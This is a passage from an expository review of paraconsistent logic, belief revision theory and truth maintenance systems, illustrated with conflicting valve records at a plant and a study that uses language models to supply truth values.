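Logicians can also keep the classical rules and limit how premises can be combined. The Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski published the first formal paraconsistent logic in 1948. He treated premises like statements by different people in a discussion. Each person's statements may be consistent, but they can't be combined with anyone else's. This resembles how Lewis kept his beliefs about Princeton separate, but it also blocks harmless combinations.

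Rescher and Manor (1970), in *On inference from inconsistent premisses*, allow premises to be combined as far as consistency permits. They consider every maximal consistent subset, which is a consistent selection of premises that would become inconsistent if any of the others were added. The plant's four statements have two:

- The valve is open; if the valve is open, the tank fills; the alarm has a battery.
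- The valve is closed; if the valve is open, the tank fills; the alarm has a battery.

Each subset is consistent, so a program can apply all of classical logic inside it without explosion. It can then accept only what follows from every subset or, more leniently, whatever follows from at least one.

| Conclusion | From every subset | From some subset |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm has a battery (*r*) | yes | yes |
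| The tank fills (*q*) | no | yes |
| The valve is open (*p*) | no | yes |
| The valve is closed (*not-p*) | no | yes |
| The alarm has no battery (*not-r*) | no | no |

Rescher and Manor found the lenient standard too broad, because it can accept contradictory conclusions, as it does here about the valve. They found the strict one too narrow. Their compromise is to prefer some subsets to others and accept what follows from every preferred subset. For example, if the plant trusts inspections more than the register, only the second subset is preferred, and the computer infers that the valve is closed.

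Database researchers use the same idea when they look for answers that hold in every "repair". A repair is a largest possible part of the data that is consistent with the database's rules. The system works out the answer under each repair without deleting any data. A more lenient standard, which researchers call brave, accepts any answer that holds in at least one repair.

Repairs differ from Rescher and Manor's maximal consistent subsets because a repair cannot remove rules. Suppose a store contains two entries, that the valve is open and that the tank is not filling, and a rule that the tank fills if the valve is open. Removing any one of the three restores consistency, so there are three maximal consistent subsets. There are only two repairs, each of which removes one of the entries. Keeping the rule is sensible if it is well established, but it would hide the fault if the rule were wrong.

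A still more cautious standard uses only the data that all the repairs share. Suppose a valve is listed as half open in one record and fully open in another. Both repairs imply that the valve is not closed, so we can draw that conclusion under the strict standard, but not under the more cautious one, because neither record belongs to every repair.

The strict standard also gives odd results for the author who makes 100 claims and admits that at least one is false. If the claims are independent, there are 101 maximal consistent subsets, each formed by dropping either one claim or the admission. Every claim is missing from one subset, so no claim follows from all of them. All the subsets do imply that at least 99 of the claims are true. But if each claim is 99% likely to be true, the chance of two or more mistakes is about 26%, so this conclusion is much too confident. The method removes only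 as much as is needed to restore consistency, and the author may have made more errors than that.

The conclusions also depend on how a source records its information. Suppose the inspector had written one entry, "the valve is closed and the alarm has a battery", and the battery appeared nowhere else. The subset with the register entry would have to leave out the whole note, so the program could no longer conclude under the strict standard that the alarm has a battery. In *A Strengthening of the Rescher–Manor Consequence Relations*, the logician Batens (2003) recommends these subset-based methods where each premise comes from a different source. Batens also proposes an extension that keeps the undisputed part of a compound statement when others dispute only the rest, which would restore the conclusion about the battery.

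The number of subsets doubles with each independent dispute like the one about valve V, so 20 disputes produce 2^20 subsets, or just over a million. A program does not always have to list them all, but Bienvenu and colleagues find that their four-valued queries are generally easier to compute than queries over repairs.

Bienvenu and colleagues prove that neither approach is always more cautious than the other. In the spare part example, the four-valued logic does not yield a conclusion that every repair supports. Conversely, suppose an open valve triggers a drain, a closed valve triggers an inspection, and the plant shuts down whenever a drain and an inspection coincide. If the records list the valve as both open and closed, a four-valued system whose rules obey modus ponens would conclude that the plant shuts down. No repair contains both records, so this conclusion does not follow even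 under the brave standard. The subset method looks better here, because the valve, whether open or closed, cannot have triggered both the drain and the inspection.

### Recovering the lost inferences

Other logics are designed to behave classically wherever there is no conflict. In logics of formal inconsistency, which began with the logician Newton da Costa, claims can be marked as consistent within the language itself. A and *not-A* do not prove everything on their own, but they do if A is also marked as consistent. The plant's engineers could mark the entries about valve W as consistent and use disjunctive syllogism on them as usual. If a conflicting report about valve W arrived later, explosion would return until someone removed the mark, so the engineers would need to be careful about which entries they mark.

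Adaptive logics, which Batens pioneered, do not need anyone to vouch for a claim in advance. They treat claims as consistent until a contradiction turns up, and then withdraw the inferences that relied on that assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in symbols, which could describe a control panel with these five entries:

- The valve is open.
- The valve is not open, or the tank is filling.
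- The tank is not filling, or the warning light is on.
- The warning light is off.
- The warning light is on, or the fuse has blown.

A program might start with the last two entries and conclude that the fuse has blown. From the other entries, it then concludes that the tank is filling and that the light is on. This contradicts the entry that the light is off, so the program can no longer use that entry to rule out "the light is on", and it withdraws its conclusion about the fuse. It received no new information in between, but it had not yet derived the contradiction when it drew that conclusion.

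This is closer to how people reason, and it restores the ordinary conclusion about valve W and tank 2. But an engineer who asked about the fuse early would have received an answer that the program later retracted. The final conclusions of an adaptive logic are those that no further reasoning would overturn, and a program may be unable to determine when it has reached them. Batens's *Towards the Unification of Inconsistency Handling Mechanisms* shows that the main ways of reasoning from maximal consistent subsets can themselves be described as adaptive logics.

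Bryson Brown and Priest proposed another method, "chunk and permeate", in 2004. It divides the premises into consistent chunks and specifies which conclusions may pass from one chunk to another. Their example was the early calculus, which treated infinitely small quantities as zero at some points and not at others. To find how fast *x*² changes, a mathematician of the time could reason like this:

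1. In the first chunk, the small quantity *d* is not zero, so it is possible to divide by it: ((*x* + *d*)² − *x*²)/*d* = 2*x* + *d*.
2. Only this result passes to the second chunk.
3. In the second chunk, *d* is zero, so the answer is 2*x*.

The answer is correct. If "*d* is not zero" had passed into the second chunk along with the result, that chunk would have been inconsistent. Brown and Priest later gave a similar account of Niels Bohr's model of the atom. In that model, electrons orbit without losing energy, but the electrical theory Bohr also used implied that they must lose it.

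Chunk and permeate lets some conclusions pass between otherwise separate compartments, much as Cyc's microtheories inherit general facts. The method depends on someone knowing which conclusions are safe to pass on. Physicists and mathematicians could rely on years of successful practice, but the designer of a new database may have none.

### A language model as the source

All these logics take their premises as given. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, which extends a 2025 conference paper, use a language model to supply Belnap's values. For each simple statement, their program asks the model separately whether it can verify the statement and whether it can refute it:

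| | Model can refute it | Model cannot refute it |
|---|---|---|
| **Model can verify it** | both | true |
| **Model cannot verify it** | false | neither |

The program asks the model each question several times and stores the majority answer, so that the value cannot change halfway through an argument. A separate reasoning program applies a paraconsistent logic to the stored values. Allen and colleagues prove that, with a model used in this way, the reasoning program still proves only what follows from its premises and can prove everything that does. These guarantees do not ensure that the model's answers are correct.

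In an evaluation of the verdicts, six models judged 400 question-and-answer pairs from each of two tests, one of graduate-level science and one of short factual questions. Half the answers were right. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well behind the best. They were scored by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to spotting right and wrong answers. On the science test, the larger models scored 0.70 with the two-question method and 0.63 when they answered only "true" or "false".

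The two-question score covers only the 59% of pairs for which the verdict was plainly true or false. The models both verified and refuted about 30% of the pairs, and neither verified nor refuted 11%. The true-or-false method had to judge every pair, so part of the improvement may come from skipping hard cases. A fairer test would let both methods skip the same number of pairs.

How often pairs received the value "both" also depended heavily on the model. In one version of the factual test, the GPT models gave it to 59% of the pairs on average, while the Claude models gave it to about 20% on the same questions. A "both" from such a system therefore partly reflects how readily the model answers that it can verify or refute something.

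Allen and colleagues then built a demonstration on medication safety. The store began with 228 statements, made up of 28 general rules and 200 facts about which drugs belong to which classes. They deliberately made some of the rules false, including one that says benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives that includes Valium, are not addictive. The test worked as follows:

1. The program applied the rules to the facts and inferred 712 further statements, such as "Valium is not addictive" and "Valium is a sedative".
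2. It asked GPT-4o to verify and to refute each inferred statement.
3. When the model refuted a statement, the program stored the refutation beside the statement and recorded a contradiction.

It found 92 contradictions. Of these, 25 concerned the claim that opioids are not addictive, 15 that antipsychotics have no effect on metabolism, 11 that beta-blockers are safe for people with asthma, and 11 the claim about benzodiazepines. The store also supported two statements that the model could neither verify nor refute. One was that aspirin is safe for the heart, where uncertainty is reasonable. The contradictions did not spread to the rest of the store. The run took under 13 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for the model.

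The false rules did not contradict anything in the original store, so a check for internal consistency would have missed them. The program exposed them by adding a second source that contradicted them. When all 25 opioids produce the same conflict, a pharmacist can also guess from the pattern that a general rule is wrong, rather than 25 separate facts.

However, a much simpler program could have produced the same list by inferring the 712 statements, asking the model about each one and printing the disagreements, without storing both sides together. Paraconsistent logic becomes useful only when the system has to keep drawing conclusions before anyone has resolved the disagreements. The demonstration does not measure how much better those conclusions are than the alternatives, and Allen and colleagues leave a comparison with classical reasoning to future work. They also planted the errors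 themselves, in a field that language models know well. If the model makes the same mistake as a rule, it will verify the false conclusion and no contradiction will appear.

### Is tolerance too weak, or too comfortable?

A critic might object that these logics give up inferences people need and that they leave the false record in place. The first objection is fair to plain LP, which loses modus ponens everywhere, but less fair to the alternatives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares classical logic to Newtonian physics, which works well for everyday objects but breaks down in extreme conditions. On this view, people can keep using classical logic for consistent information. Adaptive logics and consistent subsets put that into practice, and four-valued databases with Horn rules lose nothing when their data are consistent.

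Some weakness in the logic is desirable where the records conflict. The program should not conclude that the tank fills when half its evidence indicates that the valve is closed. But the operator still has to decide whether to open the outlet, and the answer "both" doesn't help her decide. She needs a reason to trust one record over the other, and none of these logics supplies one unless someone builds in a preference.

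The complaint about leaving the error in place is harder to answer. If the plant's staff deleted one record at random, they would have an even chance of deleting the true one, and they would lose the warning either way. Keeping both records lets the computer continue answering questions about the alarm while someone checks the valve. But if nobody checks it, the false entry stays, the computer still can't give useful answers about the tank, and under more permissive rules it keeps drawing conclusions from the false entry.

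Tolerating a contradiction also does not always locate the error behind it. When the register and the inspector disagree about the valve, the program marks the valve "both", which is the right place to look. In the case with the gauge, the store contains the entries that the valve is open and that the tank is not filling, and a rule that obeys modus ponens adds that the tank is filling. The program then marks the tank as disputed, while the false entry about the valve still counts as plainly true. To find that entry, someone has to trace the conclusion about the tank back to it, and the truth values do not record how the conclusion was derived.

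## How does belief revision theory remove a contradiction, and can the repair stay local?

Someone eventually has to withdraw one of the conflicting records about valve V. Belief revision theory studies how a reasoner should do this and which other beliefs it should give up as well. The dominant version is the AGM theory, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. It grew partly out of Alchourrón and Makinson's work on how legal codes change, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006).

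### Expansion, contraction and revision

The AGM theory represents a reasoner's beliefs by a belief set *K*, which contains all its own logical consequences. Nobody actually holds that many beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi read *K* as everything the reasoner is committed to believing. If Cn(*X*) stands for everything that follows from *X*, the theory's operations are:

- Expansion adds *p* and removes nothing: *K* + *p* = Cn(*K* ∪ {*p*}).
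- Contraction, *K* ÷ *p*, removes enough beliefs that *p* no longer follows, and adds nothing.
- Revision, *K* ∗ *p*, adds *p* and removes enough beliefs to keep the result consistent.

The Levi identity defines revision as contraction followed by expansion: *K* ∗ *p* = (*K* ÷ *not-p*) + *p*. When a reasoner learns that a valve is closed, it first drops the belief that the valve is open, then adds the new belief.

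Six basic postulates state what any rational revision must satisfy:

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | *K* ∗ *p* = Cn(*K* ∗ *p*) | The result contains all its own consequences. |
| Success | *p* ∈ *K* ∗ *p* | The reasoner accepts the new belief. |
| Inclusion | *K* ∗ *p* ⊆ *K* + *p* | Nothing comes in except the new belief and what follows from it and the old ones. |
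| Vacuity | If *not-p* ∉ *K*, then *K* ∗ *p* = *K* + *p* | If the new belief conflicts with nothing, the reasoner gives up nothing. |
| Consistency | If *p* is consistent, so is *K* ∗ *p* | Only a self-contradictory input can produce a contradiction. |
| Extensionality | If *p* and *s* are logically equivalent, *K* ∗ *p* = *K* ∗ *s* | The wording of the new belief makes no difference. |

People often break the rules of belief revision theory. Camargo (2026) explains in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* that this does not refute the theory, because it describes rational revision, not actual human behavior.

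### Revising the valve records

Suppose the plant's computer believes that valve V is open (*p*), that the tank fills if the valve is open (*if p then q*), and that the alarm has a battery (*r*). Then the inspector's note arrives: the valve is closed (*not-p*). If the computer stores a belief base, which is just the list of these three entries, the revision goes as follows:

1. Find the remainders, which are the largest parts of the list that do not imply *p*. There is only one, containing *if p then q* and *r*.
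2. Apply a selection function, which picks the best remainders, and keep only what the chosen ones have in common. With a single remainder there is nothing to choose.
3. Add *not-p*.

The computer now believes that the valve is closed, that the tank fills if the valve is open, and that the alarm has a battery. It no longer believes that the tank is filling (*q*), because that statement was never on the list itself and depended on an entry that is now gone.

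With a belief set, *q* is a member of *K* in its own right, and so are many weaker statements, including "the valve is open or the tank is filling" and "the valve is open or the tank is not filling". Both follow from *p*, and together they imply *p*, so to give up *p* the computer has to give up at least one of them. If it later learns that the valve is closed, it will conclude that the tank is filling if it kept only the first statement, or that the tank is not filling if it kept only the second.

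The same choice arises for the battery, so there are four remainders if we ignore every other subject. The selection function can choose any one or more of them, which gives 15 possible selections, including these:

| Number of remainders selected | Belief about the tank | Belief about the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One | It is filling | It has a battery |
| A different one | It is not filling | It has a battery |
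| Both of these | None | It has a battery |
| All four | None | None |

All of these outcomes satisfy the six postulates, so the theory doesn't determine whether the tank belief survives, or even whether the computer keeps its beliefs about the battery. A theorem shows that a revision satisfies the postulates exactly when some selection function produces it, so a designer who accepts the postulates still has to choose that function.

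Two computers can also hold the same belief set and rightly revise it differently. Suppose a gauge at a second plant reports that the tank is filling, so that plant's list reads "the valve is open", "the tank is filling" and "the alarm has a battery". If we add the rule to this list too, it has exactly the same consequences as the first plant's list. After the inspector's note, the second computer still believes that the tank is filling, because the gauge reported it, while the first does not. A belief base represents this difference directly, but with a belief set, the selection function has to encode it.

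Belief bases also let a reasoner repair a contradiction it already holds. An inconsistent base still has separate entries, so the reasoner can restore consistency by removing some of them, an operation called consolidation. This doesn't work for belief sets, because in classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence (explosion). There is therefore only one inconsistent belief set, and it doesn't show which beliefs the reasoner started with.

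One way to remove a contradiction is to find its kernels, the smallest groups of entries that together produce it. If the register and the inspector disagree about the valve, the only kernel consists of their two entries. If the store contains "the valve is open", the rule and "the tank is not filling", the kernel contains all three. The program must remove at least one entry from each kernel, but it can leave the alarm entry alone because that belongs to none. The kernels give the operator a complete list of the entries that might be wrong, which the truth values "both" and "true" could not, but they don't show which ones are wrong.

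### Deciding which belief goes

Gärdenfors proposed that a reasoner rank its beliefs by "epistemic entrenchment" and give up less entrenched beliefs more readily. When the reasoner contracts its belief set *K* to remove *p*, it keeps a belief *q* only if "*p* or *q*" is more entrenched than *p*.

The tank example shows why this condition makes sense. If a gauge has shown that the tank is filling, the computer has evidence for "the valve is open or the tank is filling" that does not depend on the valve. It can rank that statement above "the valve is open", and so keep the belief that the tank is filling when it gives up the belief that the valve is open. If the computer inferred that the tank was filling only from the valve being open, it has no such evidence, so the two statements rank equally and it gives up both beliefs. The ranking can therefore give the right result in both plants, provided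 that someone has built the source of each belief into it.

Entrenchment was meant to measure how useful a belief is for inquiry and deliberation, not how likely it is to be true. Laws of nature normally rank above single facts because they explain more. This can protect a false rule. In the medication demonstration by Allen and colleagues, one of the planted errors was the rule that opioids are not addictive. If a program that ranked rules above facts learned that a particular opioid was addictive, it would keep the rule and give up the true belief that the drug was an opioid. It could repeat the mistake for all 25 opioids in the store, and the store would then be consistent.

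Almeida and Casals (2026) observe in *From Doyle to AGM* that belief revision theory offers little guidance on how to obtain a ranking of beliefs from users, data or experts. This is a serious gap, because the ranking largely determines which beliefs are given up to remove a contradiction.

An error can also return after the reasoner has removed it. AGM contraction satisfies a much-disputed postulate called recovery, *K* ⊆ (*K* ÷ *p*) + *p*, so removing a belief and then adding it back restores all the original beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who believes that George is a mass murderer, and therefore that he is a criminal. They learn something that makes them give up both beliefs, and later learn that George is a shoplifter, which implies that he is a criminal after all. By recovery, they must again believe that he is a mass murderer.

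This happens because the contraction kept the statement "if George is a criminal, George is a mass murderer", which followed from the original belief. Nobody would list such a statement as an independent belief, and contraction on a belief base does not have to satisfy recovery.

### When the new information is false

The success postulate requires a reasoner to accept the newest input, even when it contradicts older beliefs. If the inspector misread the valve, a computer that follows the theory will replace a true belief with a false one, and may drop other true beliefs that conflict with the false one.

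How often this does harm depends on how reliable the sources are. Suppose stored entries are right 95% of the time, incoming reports are right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. When a report contradicts an entry on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. The chance that the entry is right and the report wrong is 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38, and the chance of the reverse is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. The entry is therefore right in 0.38/0.41, or about 93%, of these conflicts, yet under the success postulate the computer accepts the report every time.

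Repeated revision can also erase the evidence of a disagreement. In 1997 the computer scientists Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed postulates for repeated revision. Under one of them, if a new input contradicts the previous one, the reasoner should end up with the same beliefs as if it had never received the previous one. Suppose the inspector correctly reports that valve V is closed, then a faulty sensor reports that it is open. The computer will believe what it would have believed without the inspection. It keeps no record that the inspector disagreed, because, as Camargo points out, AGM belief sets contain claims about the world and not records of who reported them.

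Newer information should take priority when the world has changed. Theorists call changing beliefs for this reason updating, and distinguish it from revision, in which the reasoner learns more about an unchanged situation. A computer that attaches a time to each entry can keep both Monday's and Tuesday's entries about the valve without contradiction.

For genuine conflicts, several methods let the reasoner refuse an input:

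- In semi-revision, the computer adds the input to its base and then consolidates. The input competes with the old entries on equal terms and may be the one that goes.
- In credibility-limited revision, the computer has a set of sentences it regards as credible. It revises normally by these and ignores all others.
- In selective revision, it accepts part of an input. If the inspector writes that the valve is closed and that the alarm has a battery, the computer can take only the claim about the battery.

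An explanation sometimes makes an incredible claim credible. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (Booth and Varzinczak, 2026) gives the example "My five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles today". A listener might reject this at first, but accept it on hearing that the king had visited a local school. Older versions of credibility-limited revision rule this out if they require whatever follows from a credible sentence to be credible too. The claim that the visit and the lunch both happened is credible, and it implies that the lunch happened, so the lunch would have to be credible without the explanation. Booth and Varzinczak's operators drop that requirement.

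Refusing inputs protects the store's existing errors along with its true beliefs. If the plant treats its register as beyond doubt, no inspection can correct it. Refusing an input also leaves the belief set unchanged, so no record of the disagreement remains there, just as when the newest input wins. Booth and Varzinczak suggest that a reasoner might put such a claim on hold until further explanation arrives. A designer who wants to learn from these conflicts would need to store the held claims where people can inspect them.

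### Keeping unrelated beliefs out of it

As the table of selections showed, a computer can satisfy all six postulates and still drop its belief about the alarm when it learns that the valve is closed. *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages* (Parikh, 1999) describes the extreme case, in which a reasoner discards every old belief whenever a new one conflicts with any of them. This "trivial update" is consistent and satisfies the six postulates, but no sensible person would revise that way. Someone who turns out to be wrong about where their children are has no reason to change their mind about an election in India.

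Parikh's remedy is to divide the vocabulary into topics. A belief set splits into two topics if the whole set follows from two statements, *A*, which uses only the first topic's vocabulary, and *B*, which uses only the second's. Parikh's axiom P then requires that new input about the first topic revise only *A* and leave *B* unchanged. Suppose a person believes only that Barbara is rich and Susan is beautiful. If they then meet Susan and change their mind about her looks, they should still believe that Barbara is rich. The axiom would not require this if they believed that Barbara had made her money as the agent of Susan, a beautiful model, because that belief connects the topics.

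Parikh proved that every belief set has a single finest division into topics, so nobody has to choose one. He also proved that some revision method satisfies both the six postulates and axiom P. The ordinary AGM construction does not guarantee both, but Kourousias and Makinson's *Parallel interpolation, splitting, and relevance* shows how to modify it so that it does.

Dividing beliefs into topics also reduces computation. If 100 yes-or-no statements form 20 independent topics of five, a revision confined to one topic involves 2^5 = 32 combinations of true and false, instead of 2^100 (about 10^30) for all 100 statements.

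In the plant, axiom P rightly protects the belief about the alarm, but it also protects the false conclusion about the tank. The statements "the valve is open", "if the valve is open, the tank fills" and "the alarm has a battery" produce the same belief set as "the valve is open", "the tank is filling" and "the alarm has a battery". No statement in the second list connects the valve with the tank, so they are separate topics under Parikh's definition. When the computer learns that the valve is closed, the repair stays local, but the axiom requires the computer to keep believing that the tank is filling, a conclusion it drew from the mistaken belief that the valve was open.

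The division into topics also depends on the initial choice of vocabulary, so the same starting beliefs can be revised in different ways. Parikh gives the example of a parent who believes that both children, Vikram and Uma, are out at a film, and then finds Uma at home. If the basic statements are "Vikram is home" and "Uma is home", they are separate topics, and the parent must still believe that Vikram is out. If the basic statements are "Uma is home" and "Vikram and Uma are both home or both out", the parent keeps the belief that they are together and concludes that Vikram is home too.

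A designer can avoid the trouble with the tank by dividing the list of entries instead of the belief set. The rule mentions both the valve and the tank, so entries that share vocabulary with it belong to the same topic, and the alarm stays separate. The list preserves information about how the beliefs are connected, which logical closure destroys.

In propositional logic, which treats simple statements as units, topics that share no vocabulary are consistent together if each is consistent on its own. So any contradiction lies within a single topic. This is not always true in languages that can express identity and so count things. One topic might imply that exactly two things exist and another that at least three do, so the two contradict each other even though they share no subject matter.

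### When topics overlap

In a large store of beliefs, almost everything may be connected. Samir Chopra and Parikh give the example of a chain linking Bill Clinton's problems over Monica Lewinsky to the bombing of Iraq, the price of oil and the cost of a flight to India. People do not usually think about these together, but a newspaper article can link them. If every such link merges two topics, the store may end up with only one topic.

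Chopra and Parikh, in *An Inconsistency Tolerant Model for Belief Representation and Belief Revision*, therefore let topics share vocabulary. Each topic must be internally consistent, but topics may contradict one another. To answer a question, the program combines every topic that shares vocabulary with the question and applies classical logic to the result. It reports a conflict if the combined contents are inconsistent, and otherwise answers yes, no or unknown. The program does not use the valve records to answer the alarm question, so the contradiction does not affect the answer.

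The weakness is that the answers depend on how someone has grouped the records. Parsia (2009), in *Topic-Sensitive Belief Revision*, demonstrates this with four formulas, which could stand for these records:

- (1) The tank is empty.
- (2) If the valve is open, the tank is not empty.
- (3) If the switch is on, the valve is open.
- (4) The switch is on.

They cannot all be true. Suppose an operator asks whether the valve is open:

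| Grouping | Records consulted | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 together, 3 and 4 together | All four | Conflict |
| 1 alone, 2 alone, 3 and 4 together | 2, 3 and 4 | Yes |
| Each record alone | 2 and 3 | Unknown |

The same plant records might lead the operator to open the outlet under one grouping but not under another. Parsia objects that requiring each topic to be consistent also forces a statement and its negation into different topics, even though nothing could be more closely related. Parsia would rather keep both sides of a contradiction in one topic that shares no vocabulary with the rest, so that the whole error stays within that topic.

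Chopra and Parikh's own example of an overbooked airline shows how locally consistent beliefs can produce false answers. The airline has accepted 110 reservations for a flight with 100 seats. When asked about a passenger, the system consults only that passenger's reservation and the limit of 100. These are consistent, so it tells all 110 passengers that they have a seat, which is false for ten of them. Parsia thinks it would be better to conclude that the flight is overbooked.

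Revision raises the same difficulty. The program can separately revise each topic the input mentions, but topics that contradicted each other may still do so afterwards. Or it can merge those topics first, which exposes their conflicts but gradually destroys the division into topics.

### Searching outward from the problem

*Local Change* (Wassermann and Hansson, 1999) defines versions of the belief revision operations that consider only the part of a belief base relevant to the matter at hand, without fixing the topics in advance. The program can make that part consistent and leave contradictions elsewhere for later.

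Wassermann (2000), in *Local Diagnosis*, applies this to finding faults in an electronic circuit. The circuit has 11 components. Its description consists of 22 rules about how they behave and 11 assumptions that they work properly. An engineer observes that input C is off and output F is off. If component Y works, C being off should turn on the signal E, and if component Z works, E should turn on F. So the observation contradicts the description, and the program looks for the cause:

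1. It starts from C and F, the statements in the observation.
2. It follows links to the statements and components that depend on them, then to those that depend on these, and so on.
3. It collects the rules and assumptions about the components it has reached.
4. It looks for the smallest sets of assumptions whose removal restores consistency.

The search reaches three components, so the program examines ten sentences, including the observation, instead of 34. One component turns out to be irrelevant. The program concludes that either Y or Z is faulty, which is all that can be inferred from the observation.

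This method handles shared vocabulary because it follows the links between entries instead of assuming that there are none. But it needs the right links, and a general store of knowledge doesn't come with the equivalent of a circuit's wiring diagram. A missing link could hide the faulty entry. If nearly everything is linked, the search may also take in most of the store.

Tanaka (2005), in *The AGM Theory and Inconsistent Belief Change*, objects that all such methods assume a program can isolate a consistent part. A single belief can be contradictory, and Tanaka thinks a belief about "This sentence is false" may be an example. Such a belief has no consistent part to isolate. This matters little for valves, where a program can delete a self-contradictory entry. But if a reasoner has grounds to keep such a belief, the theory would need a different logic.

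### Revision without the demand for consistency

In *Realistic Belief Revision* (1995), Restall and Slaney replace the classical logic behind AGM theory with a paraconsistent one. A belief set can then contain "the valve is open" and "the valve is closed" without containing every other statement, so a reasoner can recover from a contradiction even after closing its beliefs under logic. They show that the standard theorems connecting the postulates with ways of constructing revisions still hold, so the theory depends less on consistency than most people supposed. Their approach also lets a reasoner reduce its inconsistency gradually rather than all at once. *On Paraconsistent Belief Revision in LP*, by Schwind, Konieczny and Pino Pérez, uses the three-valued logic LP to study revision for reasoners whose beliefs may be inconsistent from the start.

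Revision may stop removing anything. In AGM theory, a reasoner gives up old beliefs because they are incompatible with the new one. In Tanaka's construction from relevant logic, the states that a reasoner can consider include one in which every sentence is true. That state is compatible with any set of beliefs and any new input, so the usual method of revision just adds the input. The computer would record that the valve is closed and still believe that it is open.

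That outcome is sometimes right, because no true belief is lost and someone can still investigate the disagreement. But the computer needs a separate reason to contract, such as a second inspection, before it will remove the false entry. Tanaka cites a proposal by Priest, the inventor of LP, that a reasoner should weigh consistency as only one of several virtues, along with simplicity and explanatory power. On this view a contradiction counts against a set of beliefs without making it unacceptable, though someone still has to decide how much it counts.

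### What exact revision costs

Almeida and Casals describe AGM revision as generally co-NP-complete, which makes it as hard as confirming that a set of linked yes-or-no statements cannot all be true. Exact revision is therefore infeasible for many large stores, even if a designer has managed to get a good ranking. Engineers who want to change one fact in a trained language model face the same problem, but without a list of entries to start from.

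Belief bases help because they are finite, and dividing them into topics helps more when the topics are small. Otherwise a program has to approximate, and Almeida and Casals note that researchers still don't understand well how approximations affect the theory's guarantees. For example, if Wassermann's search runs out of time or memory, it can stop and return the connections it has found so far, which may not reach the false entry.

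## How can a system record its reasons so that one error can be withdrawn?

A program can trace a false conclusion back to the entry behind it only if it has kept the links between them. In the 1970s, AI researchers began building truth maintenance systems, which record the reasons for each conclusion when another program draws it. Despite the name, no such system can guarantee that anything it contains is true, as Shapiro (1998) points out in *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems*.

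Recording reasons was originally meant to save work. Shapiro describes a program that adds 100 entries in order and then finds that the 101st produces a contradiction. The simplest response, chronological backtracking, is to remove the 100th entry and try again, then the 99th, and so on. If the third entry is at fault, the program removes 97 entries unnecessarily before reaching it. With a record of which entries produced the contradiction, it could go straight to those.

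*An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) illustrates the savings with a puzzle that has three two-way choices, each followed by a long calculation. Trying all eight combinations from scratch takes 24 long calculations, and chronological backtracking takes 14. A program that records which choice each result depends on needs only six, one for each option.

### Doyle's system: one view at a time

Jon Doyle published the first well-known design in 1979. It has a node for every statement and labels each node "in" if the system currently believes the statement and "out" if it doesn't. A statement and its negation can both be out, so "out" does not mean false.

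A node is in if at least one of its justifications holds. A justification lists some nodes that must be in and, optionally, some that must be out. The second list handles default reasoning. For example, "Tweety flies" is in if "Tweety is a bird" is in and "Tweety is an ostrich" is out. The plant's records could look like this:

| Node | Must be in | Must be out |
|---|---|---|
| The valve is open | The register entry | The register is wrong |
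| The valve is closed | The inspector's note | The note is wrong |
| The tank fills | The valve is open; the rule | |
| The alarm has a battery | The alarm record | The alarm record is wrong |
| Contradiction | The valve is open; the valve is closed | |

Nobody has reported a mistake, so both statements about the valve are in, and so is the contradiction. The system then repairs the store by dependency-directed backtracking:

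1. It follows the justifications back from the contradiction until it reaches assumptions, which are nodes that are in partly because some other node is out. Here they are the two statements about the valve.
2. It picks one of them as the culprit, say "the valve is open".
3. It adds a justification for "the register is wrong", which holds if the register entry and "the valve is closed" are both in.
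4. It relabels the nodes. "The register is wrong" comes in, so "the valve is open" goes out, and "the tank fills" goes out with it.

The alarm node stays in because the search never reached it. The repair is also reversible. If the staff learn that the inspector looked at the wrong valve, they can bring in "the note is wrong." "The valve is closed" then goes out, the justification from step 3 fails, and the system brings "the valve is open" and "the tank fills" back in.

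Relabeling has to deal with statements that support each other. Martins and Shapiro (1988), in *A Model for Belief Revision*, give the example of a program that knows that men are persons, persons are human and humans are persons. When told that Fred is a man, it concludes that he is a person and therefore human, and then uses the fact that he is human to derive again that he is a person. If someone withdraws "Fred is a man", the other two statements still appear to have support, but only from each other. Doyle's system therefore first marks everything that depended on the withdrawn statement as out, and then makes a second pass to bring back only what it can derive from the remaining statements.

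Step 2 is the weak point because the system has to choose which valve statement to reject before it can continue, and the records don't show which one is false. If it chooses wrongly, it will keep a false statement about the valve until something else goes wrong.

De Kleer also objected that the system can hold only one consistent view at a time. If A and B conflict, it works out the consequences of A or of B but not both, even though the conflict rules out only conclusions that depend on both. An operator who wanted to compare what follows from the register with what follows from the note would have to make the system switch between them. The only direct way to do that is to introduce a contradiction, which nobody can remove afterwards.

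### De Kleer's system: every view at once

De Kleer had been writing programs that find faults in electronic circuits, and these need to consider conflicting assumptions about the components side by side. The assumption-based design does this by attaching to every statement the sets of assumptions from which it follows. It uses four terms:

- An assumption is a decision to accept something, such as the register entry.
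- An environment is a set of assumptions.
- A nogood is an environment that leads to a contradiction. Any larger environment that contains a nogood also leads to one.
- A statement's label lists the smallest environments from which it follows, leaving out any that contain a nogood.

When the problem solver reports a new inference, the system updates the labels as follows:

1. It takes one environment from the label of each premise and merges them. It repeats this for every possible combination.
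2. It discards any result that contains a nogood or that contains another result.
3. If the conclusion is a contradiction, it records the remaining environments as nogoods and removes every environment that contains one from all labels.
4. Otherwise, if the conclusion's label has changed, it updates everything inferred from that conclusion in the same way.

In the plant example, let A1 be the decision to trust the register, A2 the inspector's note, A3 the rule and A4 the alarm record. The labels are:

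| Statement | Label |
|---|---|
| The valve is open (*p*) | {A1} |
| The valve is closed (*not-p*) | {A2} |
| The tank fills (*q*) | {A1, A3} |
| The alarm has a battery (*r*) | {A4} |

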